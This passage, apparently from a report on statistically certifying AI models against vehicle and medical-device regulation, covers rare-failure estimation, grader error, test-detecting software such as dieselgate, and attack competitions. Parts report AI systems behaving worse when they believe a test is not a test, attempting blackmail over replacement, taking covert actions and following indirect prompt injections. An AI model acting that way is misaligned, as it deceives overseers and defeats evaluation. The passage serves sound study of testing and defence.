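A test with one response per request would have made four of the five models look nearly safe. These models are much smaller than frontier models, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often those larger models fail. But the same kind of test could easily miss rare failures in them too.

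Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. For each model, they made an altered version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match the estimates from direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The calculation requires the probability of each response under both versions, so an outside certifier would need the developer's cooperation to use it on a closed model.

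The comparison can confirm the method's accuracy only for rates that direct sampling can measure. If the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 direct samples have a 99 per cent chance of containing no harmful response, so they cannot show whether the estimate is right. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even without trying to defeat the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another.

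Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, address this second problem, the variation between requests, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from a request's elicitation probability, the probability that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request can have a measurable probability even if it has never yet produced a harmful response, so it can serve as an early sign of risk. In a large set of requests, most of the risk often comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

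Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does. Jones and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each request in a small test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
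4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one request in 100,000.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives 6.1 and 4.1, so the forecast is about 0.2 per cent for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the most dangerous in 100,000. If the second measurement had been one in 20,000 instead, the last forecast would be 0.6 per cent, so a small change in the test results can change the forecast a lot.

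Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

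An error of this size could change whether a model passes. If the limit were one in 1,000 and the forecast were one in 5,000, a true probability ten times the forecast would be twice the limit. The forecasts also assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which is quick to compute but may differ from the probability that the model gives useful help with a harmful request. Their method seems better suited to deciding which models need closer study than to certifying one.

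Earlier work by Wu and Hilton (2024) covered a narrower problem. Jones and colleagues describe it as forecasting how often a model's most probable output would be one particular token when the prompts came from an artificial distribution. The later studies deal with whole responses and more realistic requests, but they need a person or an automated system to judge what each response means.

### What cheap trials can and cannot do

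A certifier can test an AI model many more times than a vehicle or medical device, because it can run as many copies at once as the available computers allow and no test damages the product. The UN braking test takes about 20 runs for each type of target, and FDA suggests testing 500 needles. Angell and colleagues collected more than three million responses from each of five models. If a response costs a tenth of a cent, the three million failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would cost $3,000.

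Language models can therefore meet much stricter statistical limits than vehicles can in a laboratory, but only for the distribution of requests the tester samples. Even if three million responses to 313 requests included no harmful answer, the upper bound on the share of other requests that could produce one would still be about 1 per cent.

Some uses of a model are also expensive to test. An agent that works for several hours on a software project might cost $10 per attempt, so three million attempts would cost $30 million. Testing for a lower failure rate, such as one in a billion responses, would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent per response. Large developers could afford that, but they would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

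### Recognising a failure

Even for vehicles, a failure on public roads is not always as easy to identify as contact with a dummy on a test track. To compare driverless cars with human drivers, IIHS researchers had to decide which incidents a person would have reported to the police. They put only 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged in that group. Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. If they had 100 crashes per million miles, they might report only 67. A driverless fleet that had 80 and reported them all would then look worse, although it was safer.

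With language models, the tester has to judge what a text means. Nobody can read three million responses, so an automated grader does most of the work, and it makes two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless response, and it misses a failure when it passes a harmful one. Let p be the true failure rate, f the share of harmless responses that it flags, and m the share of harmful responses that it misses. The grader correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of all responses and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, so:

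observed failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million responses, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless responses and misses 10 per cent of real failures. The observed failure rate is then about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the true rate. Three million responses contain about three real failures. The grader flags 2.7 of them on average, along with about 3,000 harmless responses.

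In principle the tester could subtract the false alarms by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

But this requires an extremely accurate value for f. To measure a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent to within one in a million, the tester would have to run the grader on about 3.8 billion responses known to be harmless. Importance sampling does not help either, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's responses, false alarms included.

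The same problem affects counts of requests with at least one harmful response. If a judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000 at random, 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce a harmful response within 10,000 attempts, even if the model never produced one. Olmo's figure of 17.9 per cent suggests that the judge in that experiment made fewer such errors, at least on that model's responses, but it does not show how many of the flagged responses were really harmful.

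A practical solution is to have a person recheck every flagged response. At two minutes each, 3,000 responses would take 100 hours. If the reader wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 30 remain, still ten times the number of real failures. A second reader with the same error rate would reduce those 30 to 0.3 on average. This works only if the grader and the readers make different mistakes, and a response ambiguous enough to mislead the grader may well mislead the readers too.

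Rechecking cannot recover failures that the grader never flagged, and each further check may wrongly dismiss some that it did. If the final procedure detects a share d of real failures, the upper bound after n trials with no confirmed failure is:

3 / (n × d)

If the grader and one human reader each detect 90 per cent of the failures that reach them, they detect 81 per cent of all failures in sequence (d = 0.81). Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million then takes 3.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

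Running the extra trials is feasible, but measuring the grader's detection rate is harder. The tester can give the grader known harmful responses, and if it flags all of 300, its miss rate on responses like these is probably below 1 per cent. But the rarest failures may be unlike any example the tester has. A grader that works well in English might miss every harmful answer in an unfamiliar code or language, and more trials would not reveal this. Having a person read a random sample of the responses the grader passed helps only a little. If the person reads 3,000 and finds nothing harmful, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures is 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the limit of one in a million.

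## When the test differs from use

Even a perfect grader can count only the failures that occur during the test. The failure rate in use may be much higher if users put the system in situations that the test rarely includes, or if the system behaves differently when tested. Vehicle regulators have faced both problems, and the diesel emissions scandal of 2015 led them to do more than repeat the same trials.

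### The mix of situations

A system's failure rate in use is an average over the situations it meets, weighted by how often each occurs. This mix of situations is called its operational profile. If a test uses a different mix, a system can pass it and still fail too often in use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 0.01 per cent of medical questions in English and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The acceptable failure rate is 1 per cent, and the chatbot passes if it completes 299 trials without a failure.

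| | Questions in English | Questions in other languages | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test mix | 99% | 1% | 0.05% | 86% |
| Mix in use | 70% | 30% | 1.2% | 3% |

The test mix includes only about three questions in other languages, too few to reveal the problem. If the certifier asked roughly 150 questions of each kind, the chance of missing the problem would be about 0.2 per cent. The certifier could then weight the two results by their shares of use. This chatbot stays within the limit if at most about 25 per cent of questions are in other languages, so a certificate could state that condition.

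Someone would have to keep measuring the share, though, because a model's users can change within weeks if a large customer builds it into a new product. The certifier also has to know that language matters. If failures depended on something nobody had thought to record, such as conversation length, the weighting would not correct for it.

### The diesel emissions case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected the official emissions test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. The American case covered about 590,000 vehicles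 from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

Volkswagen's software could easily detect the emissions test because the laboratory procedure was fixed and public. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes an EPA notice that lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. A car on laboratory rollers follows a set sequence of speeds and hardly needs steering. More laboratory trials would not have revealed the software, but a single road measurement could have raised suspicion.

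Software of this kind, which the law calls a defeat device, explains only part of the gap between laboratory and road. The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* reports that diesel vehicles that met the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre emitted an average of 700 to 800 in real driving. For carbon dioxide, the European Court of Auditors cites estimates that official emissions of new cars fell by almost 31 per cent between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by only 9 per cent. On those estimates, road emissions were about 7 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 40 per cent above it in 2016.

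A manufacturer can widen such a gap without a device that detects the test, by tuning the car to do well under the published conditions. Seiniger describes the scandal as test optimisation in some cases and rule-breaking in others. An AI developer can tune a model to a public benchmark in much the same way.

### Road tests and market surveillance

Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The European Commission had already set up a working group on road testing in January 2011, as its *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) records, and the scandal sped up the legislation. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was 168 milligrams per kilometre, more than twice the laboratory limit.

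The European Court of Auditors found that the road test had significantly reduced these emissions from diesel cars. But the test covers only driving within set boundaries, and the Court warned that manufacturers might now optimise for it and that emissions could stay high outside those boundaries. It suggested that authorities also test cars outside them.

The European Union's vehicle approval law (current text, 2024) requires each member state to test cars already on sale. Each state must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with two million registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests, at least ten of them covering emissions. The market surveillance authority must work independently of the approval authority. The Commission also tests production vehicles that it selects, and may not use the laboratory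 that did the original approval test.

Fifty tests a year, spread over many vehicle models, are too few to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000, but they can catch a defeat device, because a model that fails on the road every time will fail the first road test an authority gives it. The chance of catching one depends mainly on how many models and conditions the authorities test.

The law now also bans manufacturers from building in any strategy that alters a vehicle's performance during tests so that it fails to comply in normal operation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, defines a "manipulation device" as any element of design that makes a vehicle appear compliant when tested although it does not comply when driven. This definition depends on the result, so an authority does not have to prove what the engineers intended. Euro 7 has applied to new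 types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026. The regulation also requires an on-board system that monitors exhaust emissions throughout the vehicle's life and can report when they are too high.

Early surveillance results are fairly reassuring. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that no vehicle failed the standard laboratory or road tests in 2023, and that one failed a durability test. The researchers did find high emissions in some conditions. For example, one diesel vehicle emitted relatively high levels of nitrogen oxides at high altitude because it switched off part of its emissions control. Manufacturers had declared this strategy and others like it to national authorities, which had checked them and approved them in principle, but declaring them did not reduce the emissions.

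### Braking requirements for a whole operating range

Seiniger describes a similar change in the rules for automatic braking. Older regulations set a few exact tests and required nothing in other conditions. The newer UN Regulation No. 131, for heavy vehicles, sets performance requirements at every speed in the system's range. A heavy lorry must avoid a collision when it closes on the vehicle ahead at up to 70 km/h. If it closes at 100 km/h, it may hit the other vehicle at no more than 54 km/h.

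These figures apply only under listed conditions, such as a dry road and good light. The list is exhaustive, so no other condition excuses weaker performance. For example, the system must perform fully beside a metal guardrail or a signpost. But the figures do not apply to lorries with a trailer, although lorries commonly pull one.

The laboratory runs a standard set of tests and may add others anywhere in the range, so the manufacturer cannot know all the test points in advance. If a system always fails in a tenth of its operating range, ten test points chosen at random have a 65 per cent chance of revealing the weakness. If five authorities each choose ten points at random, the chance rises to 99.5 per cent. Seiniger regards these retests as essential. With only one laboratory, a loosely defined test could be weaker than an exact one, because the laboratory might choose points that are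 easy to pass.

Outside the listed conditions, the system does not have to meet the figures, but it must not switch off or "unreasonably switch the control strategy". In 2022 the Commission proposed more explicit powers to check this in passenger cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The version of Regulation 152 in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft requires the manufacturer to demonstrate this behaviour and lets the laboratory run its own tests in other conditions where it considers them justified.

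It is easy to see that a system has switched off, but harder to tell whether it has changed its strategy. Seiniger suggests working backwards from the highest speed at which the car can avoid a collision:

v = 2d × (T − t/2)

Here d is the deceleration, T is the time before the predicted collision at which the car starts to brake, and t is the time the brakes take to reach full force. On a dry road with a deceleration of 9 m/s², a car that starts to brake 0.9 seconds before the predicted collision and takes 0.4 seconds to reach full braking force can avoid the collision at up to about 45 km/h. On a wet road that allows half the deceleration, the same strategy should work up to about 23 km/h. If the car avoids a collision only up to 15 km/h on the wet road, it must have started to brake about 0.66 seconds before the predicted collision, which suggests a different strategy.

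The formula works when grip is the only difference. In fog or heavy rain, the sensors may detect the obstacle later, so a late reaction could be unavoidable. Seiniger proposes individual experiments for such cases and offers no general mathematical method for curves and junctions. If a test shows that the strategy changed, the authority still has to decide whether the change was unreasonable, and will probably depend on the manufacturer's explanation.

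### The same remedies for AI models

An authority could also require an AI model to meet a requirement across a whole range of use, such as never giving working instructions for a nerve agent in any language or format. That range is harder to sample than a brake's operating conditions, which vary along a few numerical dimensions such as speed and load. The regulation can specify the required braking performance between two listed speeds. Prompts have no comparable scale, so a pass on two similar prompts does not guarantee a pass on a third.

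Unpredictable test points are easier to carry over to AI models. A certifier would need fresh prompts for each test anyway, to keep them out of training data, and could draw some from situations the developer did not expect. Evaluators could each choose their own prompts, as vehicle authorities choose their own test speeds.

Market surveillance would be cheaper for AI than for cars because the authority would not need to buy a vehicle or hire a track. It could open an ordinary account, send prompts to the public product and compare the answers with those in the certification test. The developer would not know which account was the authority's. The comparison would also help to detect a developer that had certified one version and released another.

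The closest equivalent of a road test is to grade a random sample of real conversations. The sample reflects the mix of situations in actual use, but it raises privacy problems and comes too late to prevent the first failures. To catch some of these failures before release, the developer could have the new model answer the last message in recorded conversations with an earlier model, although users might have written different messages to the new one.

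To enforce a ban on switching strategy, a tester could run matched trials that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the model fails 1 per cent of the trials that look like tests and 3 per cent of the realistic ones, the tester needs about 760 trials of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the tester needs about 7,800 of each. Testers can run that many, but they need trials that really look like ordinary use.

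### Tools, instructions and interfaces

A model's results also depend on the software around it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the score came from a special set-up with an adapter from the provider. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quoted a score of 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up.

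The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown an even larger gap. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported 62.7 per cent with the harness of ARC Prize, which runs the test, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions, and it can also affect what the model retains from one step to the next. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) describes how the model chose which strategy notes to carry forward and used them to track objects, rules and unfinished plans.

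Both scores can be correct, because each describes a different combination of model and software. More trials on the standard set-up would make the estimate of about 70 per cent more precise, but would not show that another set-up reaches 100. A certificate that names only the model therefore does not identify what the laboratory tested.

The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. To check whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the tester should use the most effective tools a user could realistically obtain, because weaker tools could make a dangerous model look harmless. To check whether a product's safeguards work, the tester should use the product as sold and repeat the test on every interface the developer offers.

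A dispute over election information shows why the interface used in a test matters. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

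Asking the same questions on both interfaces on the same day would be a fair way to settle this, but it would require a fairly large sample. If the true error rate were one in three on both, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points with 100 questions on each, or 4 points with 1,000. A developer that sells access through both interfaces would need evidence for both anyway, since people also use products built on the developer interface.

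### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's software detected the test and changed the car's behaviour because people had designed it to deceive. A tester can measure whether a language model detects a test and changes its behaviour without settling whether it was designed to deceive. A model may recognise a test because the company in it has an implausible name or the evidence is too conveniently placed. Its behaviour may then change for an innocent reason, such as treating the scenario as fiction and playing along, which could make it look more dangerous than it is.

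*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured only whether models can recognize a test. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked to judge which came from tests and which from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both identified tests more easily when the model in the transcript was acting as an agent than when it was chatting.

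*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic experiment from the same year, tested how models behaved when given control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The difference is large, but the researchers did not assign the conclusions at random, so something else in a run, such as how closely the model read the emails, could have influenced both the conclusion and the behaviour.

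In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to actual use.

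A model's written reasoning shows only some of the cases in which it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When the company suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had seen high levels of test recognition in preliminary work on Claude Opus 4.6 and had decided not to give a formal assessment. Apollo thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Models have become much more capable since, so these results may understate how well current ones recognise tests.

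A clean result proves less if the model recognises some trials as tests. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of them and always behaves well in those. In a run of 299 trials without a failure, only about 60 then show how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real. The upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is about 5 per cent instead of 1. If the model recognises every trial, the run provides no evidence about how it behaves when it treats the situation as real.

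The tester may not know what share of trials the model recognises as tests, so the true bound is uncertain too. More realistic tests and trials built from real conversations both help. Euro 7's definition of manipulation is a useful legal template because, under a similar definition, an authority could act on a difference between tested and actual behaviour without first deciding whether a language model can have intentions.

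### Identical copies, shared weaknesses

Authorities test a sample of cars from the factory because no two are quite alike. For these tests, European Union rules require them to choose test values at random within the permitted range. Copies of an AI model can be identical, so testing a second copy provides no more information than running another trial on the first, and a tester can split one large test across thousands of copies.

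Copies of a model also share every weakness, just as one faulty update can disable a million cars at once. A forged invoice that fools one company's copy is likely to fool every other company's copy.

Shared weaknesses also make one copy a poor check on another. If each of two checkers misses a share p of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, then the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

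If two checkers each miss 1 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss one error in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many. At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first misses. A certifier that counts a second model as a safeguard should therefore measure how often the two models fail on the same cases.

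### Approval after a change

Copies of a model stay identical until the developer changes some of them or a customer fine-tunes one (trains it further on the customer's own examples). Vehicle and device regulators handle changes in different ways.

Under European type approval, the authority decides after each reported change whether the change requires new paperwork, further tests or a new approval. UN Regulation 152 treats two vehicles as different types if they differ in features that significantly affect the braking system's performance. Seven years after the last update to a car's approval file, the authority must check that the type still meets all the rules, even if nothing has changed.

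FDA can approve changes to AI in medical devices before the company makes them. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and in December 2024 FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for AI devices. In its plan, the company describes the modifications, their benefits and risks, and the methods and pass criteria it will use to test them. If FDA authorises the plan, a company that follows it can make those changes without a new application. For example, a maker of software that reads X-rays might retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still detects a stated share of fractures.

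A plan like this suits software that changes often, but it gives the company many chances to pass. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a version whose failure rate is just over the acceptable limit, and the company tests one such version every week for a year, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Small declines can also add up. If each version may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, the twentieth update could be two points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. American law applies a similar principle to competitors, who may claim equivalence only to the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

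Changes made under FDA's plans also keep the device within its intended use. A general model has no such boundary, so its developer could describe a planned change, such as a monthly round of training, but not all of its possible effects. Advance approval therefore seems better suited to narrow changes, such as a filter update, than to a new round of general training.

An authority could combine the two approaches by deciding in advance which changes require which tests:

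| Change | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Repeat the full set of trials, because any behaviour may have changed |
| New instructions, filters or a compressed version of the model | Repeat the trials most likely to be affected, with a smaller check of the rest |
| New tools, longer memory or more freedom to act | Add new scenarios, because the old ones do not cover the new abilities |
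| A shift in use beyond the limit on the certificate | Recalculate the weighted failure rate and test situations with little evidence |
| A serious incident or a failed surveillance test | Review the approval and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it |

The rules should also assign responsibility for each change. In Europe, when one company builds a chassis and another completes the vehicle, a company that modifies an approved part becomes responsible for its approval. The earlier manufacturer must pass on information about changes that could affect that approval. A similar rule for AI would make a customer that fine-tunes a model responsible for testing the result, and would require the developer to announce updates that could invalidate those tests.

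Developers would probably want a short test for small changes to a model, but a short test reliably detects only large increases in the failure rate. If the rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, 300 trials have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If it only doubles, to 0.2 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent, and even the unchanged model would produce at least one failure 26 per cent of the time.

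## Failures that an adversary searches for

The calculations so far assume that nobody is searching for failures, but some users of a language model do search for them because they want the system to fail.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose every attempt has the same failure rate, p, and the attempts are independent. The system holds k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

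P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a failure rate of one in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding.

| Failure rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

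It makes no difference to the formula whether one person makes 10,000 attempts or 1,000 people make ten each.

The tester needs many more trials than the attacker has attempts. An attacker with k attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of success if the failure rate is no higher than about 0.051/k. By the rule of three, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 58 × k trials without a failure. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, that is roughly 584,000 trials, which would cost under $600 at a tenth of a cent each. A developer could easily afford this, but the calculation assumes that the attacker draws prompts at random from the same distribution as the tester.

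### When one input is much weaker than the rest

Suppose two language models each have an average failure rate of 0.05 per cent. One fails at that rate on every prompt, while the other fails half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. If a tester gives each model 1,000 prompts drawn at random, both have a 61 per cent chance (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing the test without a failure, so the test cannot distinguish them.

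The two models are very different for an attacker. Someone who tries random prompts needs an average of 2,000 attempts to get a first success from either model. A second success takes another 2,000 attempts on average with the first model, but with the second the attacker can reuse the prompt that worked and succeed half the time on average. In ten further attempts, the chance of at least one more success is 0.5 per cent for the first model and 99.9 per cent for the second.

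The attacker can also publish the prompt. If that prompt then makes up a tenth of all requests, the second model's average failure rate rises from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent, although the model has not changed.

If one in 2,000 prompts exposes a weakness, a tester needs about 6,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If only one in a million does, the tester needs about three million. An attacker may need far fewer, because each response can contain clues about what to try next. Extreme-value forecasting doesn't account for this either, because it extrapolates from a sample of requests that nobody has refined using earlier responses.

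### How vehicle and device regulators treat attacks

UNECE counts failed runs in braking tests, but for vehicle cybersecurity its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires approval at two levels instead of a count of successful attacks. An authority first assesses how the manufacturer manages cyber risks during development, production and the rest of its vehicles' lives. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate, valid for at most three years, that the manufacturer needs to get approval for a vehicle type.

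For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks from a list of threats, including attacks on its servers, on the vehicle's communications and on software updates, and protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. The authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the documented measures. These sample tests concentrate on the highest risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing", but the regulation does not set a number of trials or a permitted rate of successful attacks.

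Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels. Before it grants its first approval, it must explain them to the other authorities, which have 14 days to comment. An authority could therefore adopt a numerical pass rule, but is not required to.

After the sale, the manufacturer must still monitor vehicles on the road and deal within a "reasonable timeframe" with any weaknesses that need a response. At least once a year, it must report new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. If its reports or responses are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals too.

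American rules for medical devices are similar. Federal law requires the maker of a device that contains software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. The maker must issue updates on a regular cycle that it can justify, and must fix critical weaknesses as soon as possible. FDA's February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, explains what evidence to submit.

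A glucose sensor that sends its readings by Bluetooth falls under both this law and the accuracy rule, which requires it to meet a set of confidence bounds. FDA gives no equivalent number for attacks because it considers the likelihood of an incident impossible to quantify from past data or modelling. It says manufacturers should instead assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness and make pessimistic assumptions, for example that the attacker controls the hospital's network.

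FDA's guidance describes a case much like the model with one weak prompt. A software fault may affect ordinary users so rarely that the manufacturer considers the risk acceptable. An attacker who finds the fault may be able to trigger it continuously, which may make the risk unacceptable.

The guidance recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the device. The test report should state the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, and the scope, duration, methods and findings of the test. FDA can then see how thoroughly the testers searched, though the guidance sets no minimum effort. FDA also asks manufacturers to track the share of known weaknesses they have fixed, and how long each fix took to produce and to reach all devices in use.

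Both regulators therefore use numerical pass rules for failures that nobody is trying to cause, and rely on risk analysis, expert testing and continuing duties for attacks. Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* likewise excludes malicious attacks from the certificate it proposes. This suggests that an AI authority should not rely on a count of random trials alone to judge the risk of misuse. But under the regulators' approach, two manufacturers can both have approved procedures even though one's product is much easier to attack, and the certificate does not show the difference.

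Repeated trials are still useful for checking repairs to a language model, because a single failed attack is poor evidence that a repair worked. If an attack used to succeed half the time, five attempts in a row would all fail only 3 per cent of the time without a repair, so five failures would show that something had changed. To show that the attack now works less than 1 per cent of the time, the tester would need 299 failures in a row.

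### Public competitions

The largest data sets on attacks against frontier models come from competitions with cash prizes. In one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people tried to make AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) break their instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

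The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, about 100 for each setting, and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per setting, the models failed in 20 to 60 per cent of settings. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all settings. At a success rate of 3.4 per cent per attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one success only 29 per cent of the time. The selected attacks did much better because the participants had already searched for attacks that worked.

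*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later three-week competition. Participants controlled one item that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

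For most of the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants kept finding successful attacks, whereas they might have run out if each model had only a few weaknesses that they could exploit once. Successes against some models rose faster at times, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may have happened after participants discovered an effective approach and reused it.

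The results also show how an average can mislead, as it did for the hypothetical model with one weak prompt. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of all attempts, but the rate was around 100 times higher for someone who already had a working attack.

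Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and it may have been vulnerable in the other 24 too. It faced about 12,000 attempts in total, or about 324 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. Even if those attempts were independent, 324 unsuccessful attempts in a scenario would rule out only success rates above about 0.9 per cent for attackers like these.

Several features of the competition make the exact rates hard to interpret. Participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the researchers counted the rest as unsuccessful. A few skilled people also contributed a large share of the successes. The paper's 95 per cent interval for one group of scenarios, 4.68 to 4.96 per cent, is probably too narrow because attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Participants made an average of 585 attempts each, so if the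 correlation between one person's attempts were 0.05, the 271,588 attempts would provide only about as much information as 9,000 independent ones.

Unlike many real attackers, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent. Some of the paper's authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the competition. The organisers reduced the risk of bias in how participants chose targets by hiding the models' names.

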